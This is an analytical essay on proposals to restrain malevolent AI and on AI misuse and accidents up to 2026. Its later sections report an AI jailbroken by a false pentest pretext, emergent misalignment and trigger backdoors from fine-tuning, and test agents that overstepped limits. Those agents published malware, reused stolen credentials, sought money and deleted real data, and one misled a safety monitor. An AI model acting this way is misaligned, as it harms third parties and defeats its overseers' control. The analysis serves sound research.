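The boards would also examine the machine rather than its owner. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that the risk from superintelligent machines "is extinction, not domination". They also wrote that machines with correctly defined goals would serve people as farming and transport do. A board that shared this view might approve a well-designed system without asking who would give it orders.

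Medical review also has a gap, because American universities review experiments on people largely to meet the terms of federal funding, and a private company that pays for its own research can often avoid review. In 2012 Facebook altered what nearly 700,000 users saw to study their moods. Cornell University, whose researchers helped analyse the results, decided its board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

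The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) lists Yampolskiy and Fox among many who had already called for such boards, and proposes a design. The design borrows mostly from the committees that oversee biological hazards, with features from those that protect human subjects and laboratory animals. But a company that sets up its own committee can also abolish it. Google dissolved an outside council on AI ethics in April 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, when employees protested about one of the members.

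A law could force companies to submit to review. In 2004, the American judge Richard Posner proposed a federal board that could forbid research that put human survival at undue risk. The board would bind unwilling companies, but it would also give a great deal of power to the government, which could stop its critics' research while exempting its own laboratories.

Pistono and Yampolskiy supported a global board. They thought it very unlikely to stop the creation of an uncontrolled AGI altogether, but expected it to limit the work severely or at least slow it down. *Unethical Research* explains how a malicious group might prevent such a board from being created. The group could spread enough false information to make the experts seem divided, as campaigners have done over climate change. Or it could bribe or threaten one small country into staying out of a treaty and build the AI there. If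 each of 190 countries had a 99% chance of resisting, to use an invented figure, the chance that all of them would resist would be 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%.

This is a serious problem for any treaty, though less serious than it looked in 2016. Training the most advanced models now takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A bribed microstate would have neither, and other countries could refuse to sell it the chips.

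Yampolskiy's other legal proposal was to make it a crime to create malevolent AI on purpose. He writes in the *Taxonomy* that until this is a crime, "very little could be done" to prevent people from doing it. Murder and sabotage are already illegal whatever tools the criminal uses, so the new law would mainly help police act before anyone got hurt. They could arrest someone for building the system, just as they can for building a bomb.

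British law already works this way for some software. Since 2008 it has been a crime to make hacking tools intended for computer offences, which would presumably cover an intelligent virus. In February 2025 the government announced plans to outlaw AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. Both measures target a narrow type of tool with an obvious purpose. A general crime of creating malevolent AI would need a definition that separates a malevolent system from an effective weapon, which Yampolskiy could not supply, and legislators would probably exempt their own army rather than write one.

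Prosecution would also fail to deter some of the other people who might make malevolent AI. Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of eleven kinds of maker includes doomsday cults and people who want to die, and both have little reason to fear prison.

### A machine that polices the others

Bostrom and Goertzel had suggested a more drastic solution, a benevolent singleton that would watch for dangerous projects anywhere in the world and stop them. Yampolskiy expected it to fail. Goertzel's version, the "AI Nanny", would be only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would oversee a worldwide surveillance network and have a built-in goal of handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

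This is the only proposal that would clearly restrain governments. To stop a secret military project, the machine would have to overpower the army protecting it. But a machine able to do that could also overpower anyone who tried to correct it. If its builders were wrong about what was good, or had built it to serve themselves, nobody could correct it for two centuries, or ever.

Yampolskiy and Fox advise people not to hand their future to machines that "do not do exactly what we want them to", because people could never take the power back. A singleton would therefore need to be proved safe before it took over.

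Barrat described Steve Omohundro's "scaffolding" approach as one possible route to such a proof. A provably safe AI helps build a more capable one and make sure it is safe too, and the new AI then does the same for its successor. The method would preserve bad goals as reliably as good ones.

### A basic income or a share of the machines

Chace's remedies are for a world in which AI works properly and its owners have all the money. A government could tax them and pay everybody a basic income. In *Two Singularities*, Chace expected Americans to strongly resist anything resembling socialism, but to accept the payments quickly once most of them clearly could not find work. He did not think the payments would be enough and wanted "an entirely new form of economy", though he admitted it was very hard to see what that should be.

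A basic income would protect people from poverty but leave them dependent on whoever pays it. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues that skilled workers in rich countries gained enough power to demand democracy and then a share of the wealth. Cheap AI labour would weaken that power just when people needed redistribution most. Alexander adds that the future might be so rich that even a tiny share, together with charity, would let the poor live very well. That may be true, but the poor would have no way to insist on receiving either.

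Trammell and Ho compare proposals for sharing the wealth after AGI, including a basic income, but deliberately set aside how the state would raise the revenue. This is a reasonable way to simplify an economic comparison. For Chace, raising the revenue is the hardest part, because the rich people in his Austrian story move their money abroad before anyone can tax it.

Common ownership would give people a claim on the machines themselves. In the happy ending to Chace's story about the 2040s, the entrepreneurs who give up their assets point out that their plan is not socialism or communism, because the state would not own anything. A blockchain would record everyone's share. People would not have to trust a government, but the engineers who run the machines could still take orders from their old boss, whatever the blockchain recorded. Even in ordinary companies, owning shares does not guarantee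 control. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, although other people own most of the company.

Alaska shows how weak a shared claim to wealth can be. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. The power to vote him out protected Alaskans more than the fund did.

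Politicians and company leaders have taken up both ideas. Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, which summarises a Washington Post article, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic is open to a basic income, while Altman used to favour one and now favours "collective ownership" of aspects of AI. An opinion article in ZNetwork (2026) says that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in May 2026 to explore worker ownership and "universal basic capital", in which people receive assets rather than handouts. The order does not itself transfer any assets, so Chace's owners would keep their machines for now.

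### Should the code be open?

Pistono and Yampolskiy thought secrecy helped the makers of malevolent AI. If only a company can read its program, outsiders cannot see what it was built to do, and the law protects the secret through copyright, patents and national security. Spy agencies have tampered with closed products, sometimes without the company's knowledge. They cited Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They called closed software unethical, though they considered a worldwide ban on it extremely unlikely.

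They also admitted that open code would let people with little technical skill turn a safe AI into a malevolent one, and that they did not know how to prevent this. They hoped that people who wanted to repair software would outnumber those who wanted to abuse it. They called OpenAI, founded in December 2015 as a nonprofit with over $1 billion in pledges, "a promising step in the right direction", but said it was too early to judge.

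OpenAI's founders had their own case for openness. In an interview about the launch, they were asked whether they would empower Dr Evil. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs working together could stop the occasional bad actor. He thought it would be much worse if Dr Evil got hold of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

Six days after the launch, Alexander (2015) responded in *Should AI Be Open?* with a story about nuclear weapons. A group of rich idealists worries that one country will monopolise the bomb, so they invent a version that anyone can make from car parts and post the instructions to every household. Any mistake in building it destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

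Alexander worried less about Dr Evil than about Dr Amoral, who does not want to hurt anyone but will not spend years on testing. If careful researchers published their methods, Dr Amoral could use them to switch on a superintelligence while the researchers were still checking theirs. The most careless person would then set the pace for everybody. If Dr Evil could actually control a superintelligence, Alexander joked, people should "cry tears of joy", because somebody would have solved the control problem. Armstrong's book implies much the same ranking of dangers.

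The disagreement depends largely on how fast AI improves. Alexander accepted that openness made most sense if AI progressed slowly and stayed easy to control, because many similar systems could then keep one another in check. He expected a sudden jump instead. Progress since 2015 has been very fast, but it has taken years rather than the single month in his example, and people can mostly direct the resulting systems. In both respects, the world so far looks more like the one in which he thought openness would work.

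Alexander was also rather relaxed about concentrated power. He argued that software costs almost nothing to copy, and that a government would break up any company that became too strong. But running AI is expensive, and someone with a million times as many chips can run a million times as many copies. Like Bostrom, he pointed out that the United States had mostly failed to exploit its nuclear monopoly. But AI is more useful than a bomb for governing one's own citizens, because it can read their messages and identify their faces. Alexander relied on the government to restrain companies, which does not help if the government itself misuses AI.

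Pistono and Yampolskiy were thinking of source code, which a skilled reader can inspect for hidden instructions. But a modern model consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can find a malicious goal simply by reading them. Publishing the weights has the benefit of letting outsiders run their own tests, but it also lets anyone remove the model's refusals with some further training. The developer cannot recall a published model or close an abuser's account.

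OpenAI changed its mind about openness quite early. In January 2016, Sutskever emailed Musk about Alexander's essay and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the emails eight years later. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding even basic technical details of GPT-4, although it released two smaller models with open weights in 2025.

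Some developers now restrict who can use their models as well as who can copy them. Herzog and colleagues describe how Anthropic limited public access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. This kept a powerful tool from many criminals but left Anthropic to decide who could have it.

### Which holders would each proposal restrain?

The table assumes that each proposal works roughly as its supporters hoped. The last column lists who would have to behave well for that to happen.

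| Proposal | Outside criminal | Insider | Company | Government | Who must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | Slightly, through shared warnings | Slightly | Yes, if inspectors can enter | Weakly, since it can refuse or leave | Member governments |
| Safety conference | No | No | Only if it agrees | No | The researchers and their funders |
| Review boards | No | Only if the work needs approval | Yes, if a law requires it | Not in secret laboratories | The board and whoever appoints it |
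| Crime of creating malevolent AI | Yes, if the police find them | Yes | Yes, but intent is hard to prove | No, since it writes the law | Legislators, police and courts |
| Benevolent singleton | Yes | Yes, once it is running | Yes | Yes | The machine and its builders |
| Basic income | No | No | It pays tax but keeps control | No, and people depend on it more | The government |
| Common ownership | No | No | Yes, if the public can dismiss its managers | No | Whoever runs the machines |
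| Open release | No, it helps them | Hidden changes are harder | Yes, through scrutiny and rivals | Partly, if others have equal systems | Most users |
| Closed release | Yes | Only through company security | No | No | The company |

Governments are the hardest to restrain, partly because most of these proposals need a government to enforce them. An international agency has the advantage that its American and Chinese inspectors would not need to trust each other's governments, since each side would have a selfish reason to report the other's cheating. But neither side would have much reason to protest if a government used AI only against its own citizens.

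### Laws and promises up to December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in prohibiting particular uses, including some by public authorities. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people, as well as "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them unfairly as a result. The police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

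These rules apply to lawful owners, so they address Chace's worry better than anything Yampolskiy proposed. They are weaker against the state, because the Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and each country decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies.

California regulates the developers instead. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The plans must explain how the developers protect unreleased model weights from theft by outsiders or their own staff. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

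The Californian law is useful against thieves and dishonest insiders, and it makes it harder for a company to hide an accident. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine would cost any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

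The White House has proposed replacing such laws with a national policy. The plan would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-written, unreviewed summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The plan had not been enacted when AGORA collected the document in July.

For now, the main national commitment is a promise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the companies accepted controls on their most advanced models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and that federal legislation could follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day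 of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside auditors, and January dates for control standards and board reviews. Audits avoid part of the dispute over openness, because a company can show an auditor what it would not show the public. An auditor could also discover an executive's secret orders to a model, which security against break-ins would not reveal.

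But the companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The accord is only "morally binding", so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would mainly risk embarrassment.

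Nobody has made comparable promises about what the government may do with its own access. According to Newsday (2026), Trump signed an order in June that lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developers agree. Semafor reported in August that the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework for these reviews. In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Early testing could reveal a dangerous flaw in time to fix it. It could also give an intelligence agency a month's head start with a new hacking tool, and without published rules, outsiders could not tell whether that use broke them.

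## Have people built or used AI for harm as these writers expected?

Since these books appeared, people have misused AI many times, mostly with ordinary models that anyone can rent or download. AI built to hurt people has been rarer and much less effective.

### Systems that turned hostile

One of the clearest cases of an AI system working against its purpose was an accident. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the method. People read four possible continuations and picked the best. A second program, called a reward model, learned from thousands of these choices to score new text, and GPT-2 then practised writing text that scored well. Training for the score alone produced gibberish,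 so the researchers subtracted a penalty when the writing drifted too far from ordinary language:

reward = score − penalty for drift

A change to the code then reversed the sign of the score. That alone would usually have produced nonsense, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Together, the two reversals trained GPT-2 to produce the lowest-scoring text that still read like English. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

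This was a small-scale version of Yampolskiy's cancer example, except that no hacker was involved. Nobody outside the project suffered. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting the people rating the text halt the training, just as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line. This would not help if the same people had reversed the sign on purpose.

In April 2023 somebody deliberately gave a language model hostile goals. They used Auto-GPT, a free program that let a model break a goal into steps and carry them out without further prompting. They told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and posted a video of the attempt. The system, called ChaosGPT, ran on GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model that OpenAI offered to any paying customer, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with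 AI*. It looked up nuclear weapons and tried to recruit other AI agents. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

ChaosGPT was malevolent AI by the strict definition, although its maker may only have wanted an audience. It also fit Yampolskiy's 2015 prediction that a company would sell the intelligence and the buyer would add the goals. It failed because the model wasn't good enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* noted at the time that such agents planned badly and repeated mistakes, but still counted individual bad actors as a serious risk. The agents of 2026 plan far better, so ChaosGPT's failure in 2023 gives little reason to expect similar agents to fail now.

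In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming exercises whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

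*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the same flawed code came with an educational purpose, so the code's apparent purpose also mattered. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that became hostile only when a message contained a particular trigger. An ordinary safety test could miss this hostility because the testers would not know the trigger.

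The researchers intended to produce a model that wrote bad code, and the wider hostility surprised them. The result matters for Yampolskiy's argument because he and Pistono worried about people who lacked the skill to build a malevolent AI but might convert a safe one. A few thousand examples were enough to change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. But a model that makes a threatening remark in one conversation out of five is too unreliable for a terrorist, who would want one that pursued the same harmful goal every time.

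A later paper, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), found a stronger effect in reward models, the kind of program whose score OpenAI accidentally reversed. It trained reward models from Llama 3.1, a small open model, on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance. It then tested them on 799 pairs, each with one harmful answer, across eight subjects. The reward model trained on finance preferred the harmful answer at least 90% of the time in every subject, including sport and home repairs. The one trained on medicine preferred it 97% of the time for legal questions but only 55% of the time for questions about relationships.

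Language models trained directly on the same pairs changed less. In a second model family, Qwen3, none came to prefer the harmful answers overall. Still, the experiment suggests a way to get the effect of a reversed sign without changing the code. If a developer trained a new model with a corrupted reward model, every correction would push it towards harm, and an engineer checking the formula would find nothing wrong.

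### Spies and thieves

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying operation carried out largely by its own AI, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes it as the first such case on record. The company attributed the operation with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude automated 80–90% of the work against about 30 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

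The spies misused Claude without altering it. They told it that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy* had included people who lie to an AI to get it to do harm. Anthropic reported that only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and that Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

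Most public information about this campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and has an interest in appearing vigilant. But the company also admitted that its product had helped foreign spies, which it had little obvious reason to invent.

By the following September, Anthropic had many more cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

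The Russian case is relevant to Yampolskiy's idea of hazardous intelligent software. When security products detected the group's spying programs, AI agents rewrote the programs until they escaped detection. But the attackers used the AI through their accounts, and the malware itself contained none. Closing those accounts could therefore interrupt the rewriting, at least until the group found another model. A virus that could think for itself would not depend on such accounts.

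The criminals in Anthropic's report mostly wanted data they could sell or use for blackmail. People Anthropic suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose collective of extortionists, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another member broke into a software company and accessed the data of roughly 200 of its customers. At an energy company, the thieves claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in customers' homes, a much smaller threat than the blackout Barrat feared.

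Governments also wanted help with surveillance. Anthropic found systems designed to identify and monitor dissidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen across the kinds of harm covered in Anthropic's report. Chace had noted in 2015 that spy agencies were short of machine-learning experts. An agency can now get some of that expertise by opening an account with an AI company or stealing one.

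Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't show typical misuse. A larger sample comes from the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the ability to organise AI agents to work together, rather than technical skill, now separated the most dangerous users from the rest. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful ones.

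In the autumn of 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its assessment of whether attacks had increased. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published by the news site The Record, reported that in September officials had not seen a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software companies were repairing flaws. The position was much the same at the start of November, when the agency's head warned in a speech of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI.

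The NCSC added that the attackers used no new weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they combined software meant for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. In its yearly review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile people faster and more efficient but probably not to change what they want. This fits Barrat's prediction that criminal applications would come before human-level AI, though most of the crimes are familiar kinds of theft done faster and so less exotic than his readers may have imagined.

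Nearly everyone in these cases used a general-purpose model. All the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which other customers use for office work and programming. Even WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals advertised in 2023 as free of ethical limits, was reportedly a modified version of an open general-purpose model.

This evidence is biased because Anthropic can observe only its own customers, so a government that trained a private model for attacks would not appear in the company's records. The NCSC's account helps because it starts from victims' reports rather than one company's users, but victims often can't tell which model an intruder used. The evidence therefore covers recorded misuse but not secret military programmes. Few of the people in these recorded cases had created malevolent AI, so a law against creating it would have caught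 few of them.

### How much can a model do alone?

In the espionage campaign of 2025, people had to correct the AI and decide when to continue. Such human involvement was still normal, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. Inside Privacy reports that more than 100 specialists wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They found that AI could help at many stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long one by itself. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and got stuck on simple errors, TechInformed reports.

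Ten months later that finding was out of date, at least for a network that nobody was defending. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good security, with help from a security firm. The NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a planted weakness for the models to find, but this one did not. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to see whether a model could find and use a way in without help.

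Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability on this network. A model that broke in only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹²). The change was also fast. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company until April.

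The test still differed from a real attack in important ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse such work. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. But many companies have weaker security than Zero Energy, and the NCSC's recent cases involved neglected weaknesses rather than ingenious attacks.

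Barrat gave a figure of a million dollars for an attack on the American grid. GPT-6.2 Astra studied an unfamiliar network and found its own way in for $168 of computing, which makes terrorists' shortage of experts look like a much weaker defence. A company's computers differ from a power station's control equipment, though, so the test does not show that the model could cause a blackout.

A terrorist would also need a version without safeguards. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the gap stays the same, people will be able to download a comparable open model between about March and June 2027, and its makers will not be able to switch it off.

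### Armies and the school in Minab

Barrat expected armies to build machines that kill without human supervision. Governments began discussing such weapons at the United Nations in 2013, the year his book came out. At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start writing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts now have two years to produce a text, but the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had suggested taking five years to write a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

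Militaries have given autonomous weapons budgets and commanders without waiting for the outcome of expert talks in Geneva. An internal Pentagon memo, which DefenseScoop described in December 2026, sets out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the department's drone programmes together by October 2027.

The most disputed case so far involves software that helps people choose targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military system made by the American company Palantir, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

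According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blamed old intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

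Both accounts could be partly true. If the intelligence was out of date, the software might have processed it correctly and still helped to select a school. A human might also have approved the strike without time to check it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers share that work, but the pace still leaves little time to check when a photograph was taken. Until the Pentagon publishes its evidence, outsiders cannot say how much the AI contributed.

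The strike is hard to classify as misuse. The army intended to attack people with Maven, but nobody has suggested that it wanted to kill schoolchildren. If the officials are right, the deaths in Minab were an accident during a deliberate use of force. Barrat asked who takes the blame when a robot kills. Maven is not a robot, but nine months after the war began, his question still had no public answer in this case.

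### Break-ins that nobody wanted

In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also entered real computer systems during security tests, without any criminal or spy directing them. They mostly used simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, and Anthropic followed on 30 July with *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

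In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much fuller analysis. In each case a tester had given Claude a fictional target and a secret to find on it, and had told Claude it had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in an outside partner's setup. None of the instructions specified which systems Claude could attack. The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

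In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library where most Python programmers get their software, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a real security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that this was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records.

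In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that judgement in September. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

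The testers had asked for an attack, but they had not asked for one on anyone real, so these were accidents. They resemble Armstrong's burning building more than Yampolskiy's malevolent machine, because the instructions left out a condition that seemed too obvious to mention.

There is also some support for Omohundro's argument, on which Barrat relied. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number, though nobody had told it to get money. Barrat's Busy Child hides copies of itself, but Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to hide what it had done and no goal beyond the exercise. One model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, though it usually continued when researchers repeated the situation.

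Anthropic's test of a new monitoring program is closer to Armstrong's warning about machines that manipulate their supervisors. The program reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and Anthropic tested whether it would have caught the incidents. It missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's repeated statements about a simulation misled the monitor as well. Other safeguards would have blocked the incident. A supervisor that relies on a model's own account can therefore be misled even when the model has no plan to deceive it.

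Better containment of the test environment would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but not every incident of this kind. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one of its own tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

All these tests bear on Barrat's claim that weaponised AI makes loss of control more likely, because the models were practising attacks with their safeguards off. When they went beyond the exercise, they were already doing something dangerous, whereas a model that ignored the limits of a spreadsheet task would do far less damage. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything, but armies and spy agencies will give those instructions, often to models without the public safeguards.

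Misuse has had more known victims than these accidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other break-ins as serious as the four. Extortionists who breached a single software company affected many more organisations than those four break-ins combined. That comparison covers only computer intrusions, and the strike on Minab killed more people than any hacking case described here.

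### The predictions so far

The table marks a prediction as borne out if events by December 2026 matched it, partly borne out if something similar happened but an important part was missing, and untested if the conditions for it have not yet arisen. Some of these statements are warnings about what could happen rather than forecasts with a date, so they are harder to refute.

| Writer and prediction | Where it comes from | Result | Reason |
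|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat: people will misuse AI before it reaches human level | Interview | Borne out | Spies and extortionists have used it against hundreds of organisations |
| Barrat and Chace: armies will have weapons that kill without supervision | Interview; a reader's notes | Partly borne out | AI helps to choose targets, but Amodei says that a human makes the final decision |
| Barrat: a terrorist could attack the American grid for about $1 million | Quotation from the book | Untested | Hacking has become cheaper, but no terrorist is known to have tried this |
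| Barrat, following Omohundro: a machine with an ordinary goal will seek resources and protect itself | Quotation from the book | Partly borne out | Mythos 5 looked for money to finish its task, but Anthropic found no goal beyond the task |
| Armstrong: a computer does what people say, not what they mean | Description of the book | Partly borne out | Models usually understand plain language, but unstated limits led to real break-ins |
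| Armstrong: an AI with superhuman skill in one key area would probably dominate the world | Extract from the book | Untested | No AI has tried to, and people still direct the most capable models |
| Yampolskiy: reversing one sign can turn a system against its purpose | Related paper | Borne out | It happened to GPT-2 in 2019, by accident |
| Yampolskiy: buyers will "just add goals" to AI that companies sell | Related paper | Borne out | ChaosGPT's user did so in 2023, and giving goals to AI agents is now routine |
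| Yampolskiy: malware with the abilities of real AI will be disastrous | Related paper, probably repeated in the book | Partly borne out | AI rewrites malware for attackers, but the results so far are theft and spying |
| Yampolskiy: AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind | Related paper | Untested | Nobody is known to have built a capable one |
| Pistono and Yampolskiy: a malevolent AI could dominate the market within a decade | Related paper | Untested | The same reason |
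| Chace: self-driving vehicles will put millions of American drivers out of work in the 2020s | Story on his blog | Not borne out so far | Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but most drivers still have jobs |
| Chace: the owners of AI might suppress everyone else | A reader's notes | Untested | Most people can still earn a living, vote and strike |
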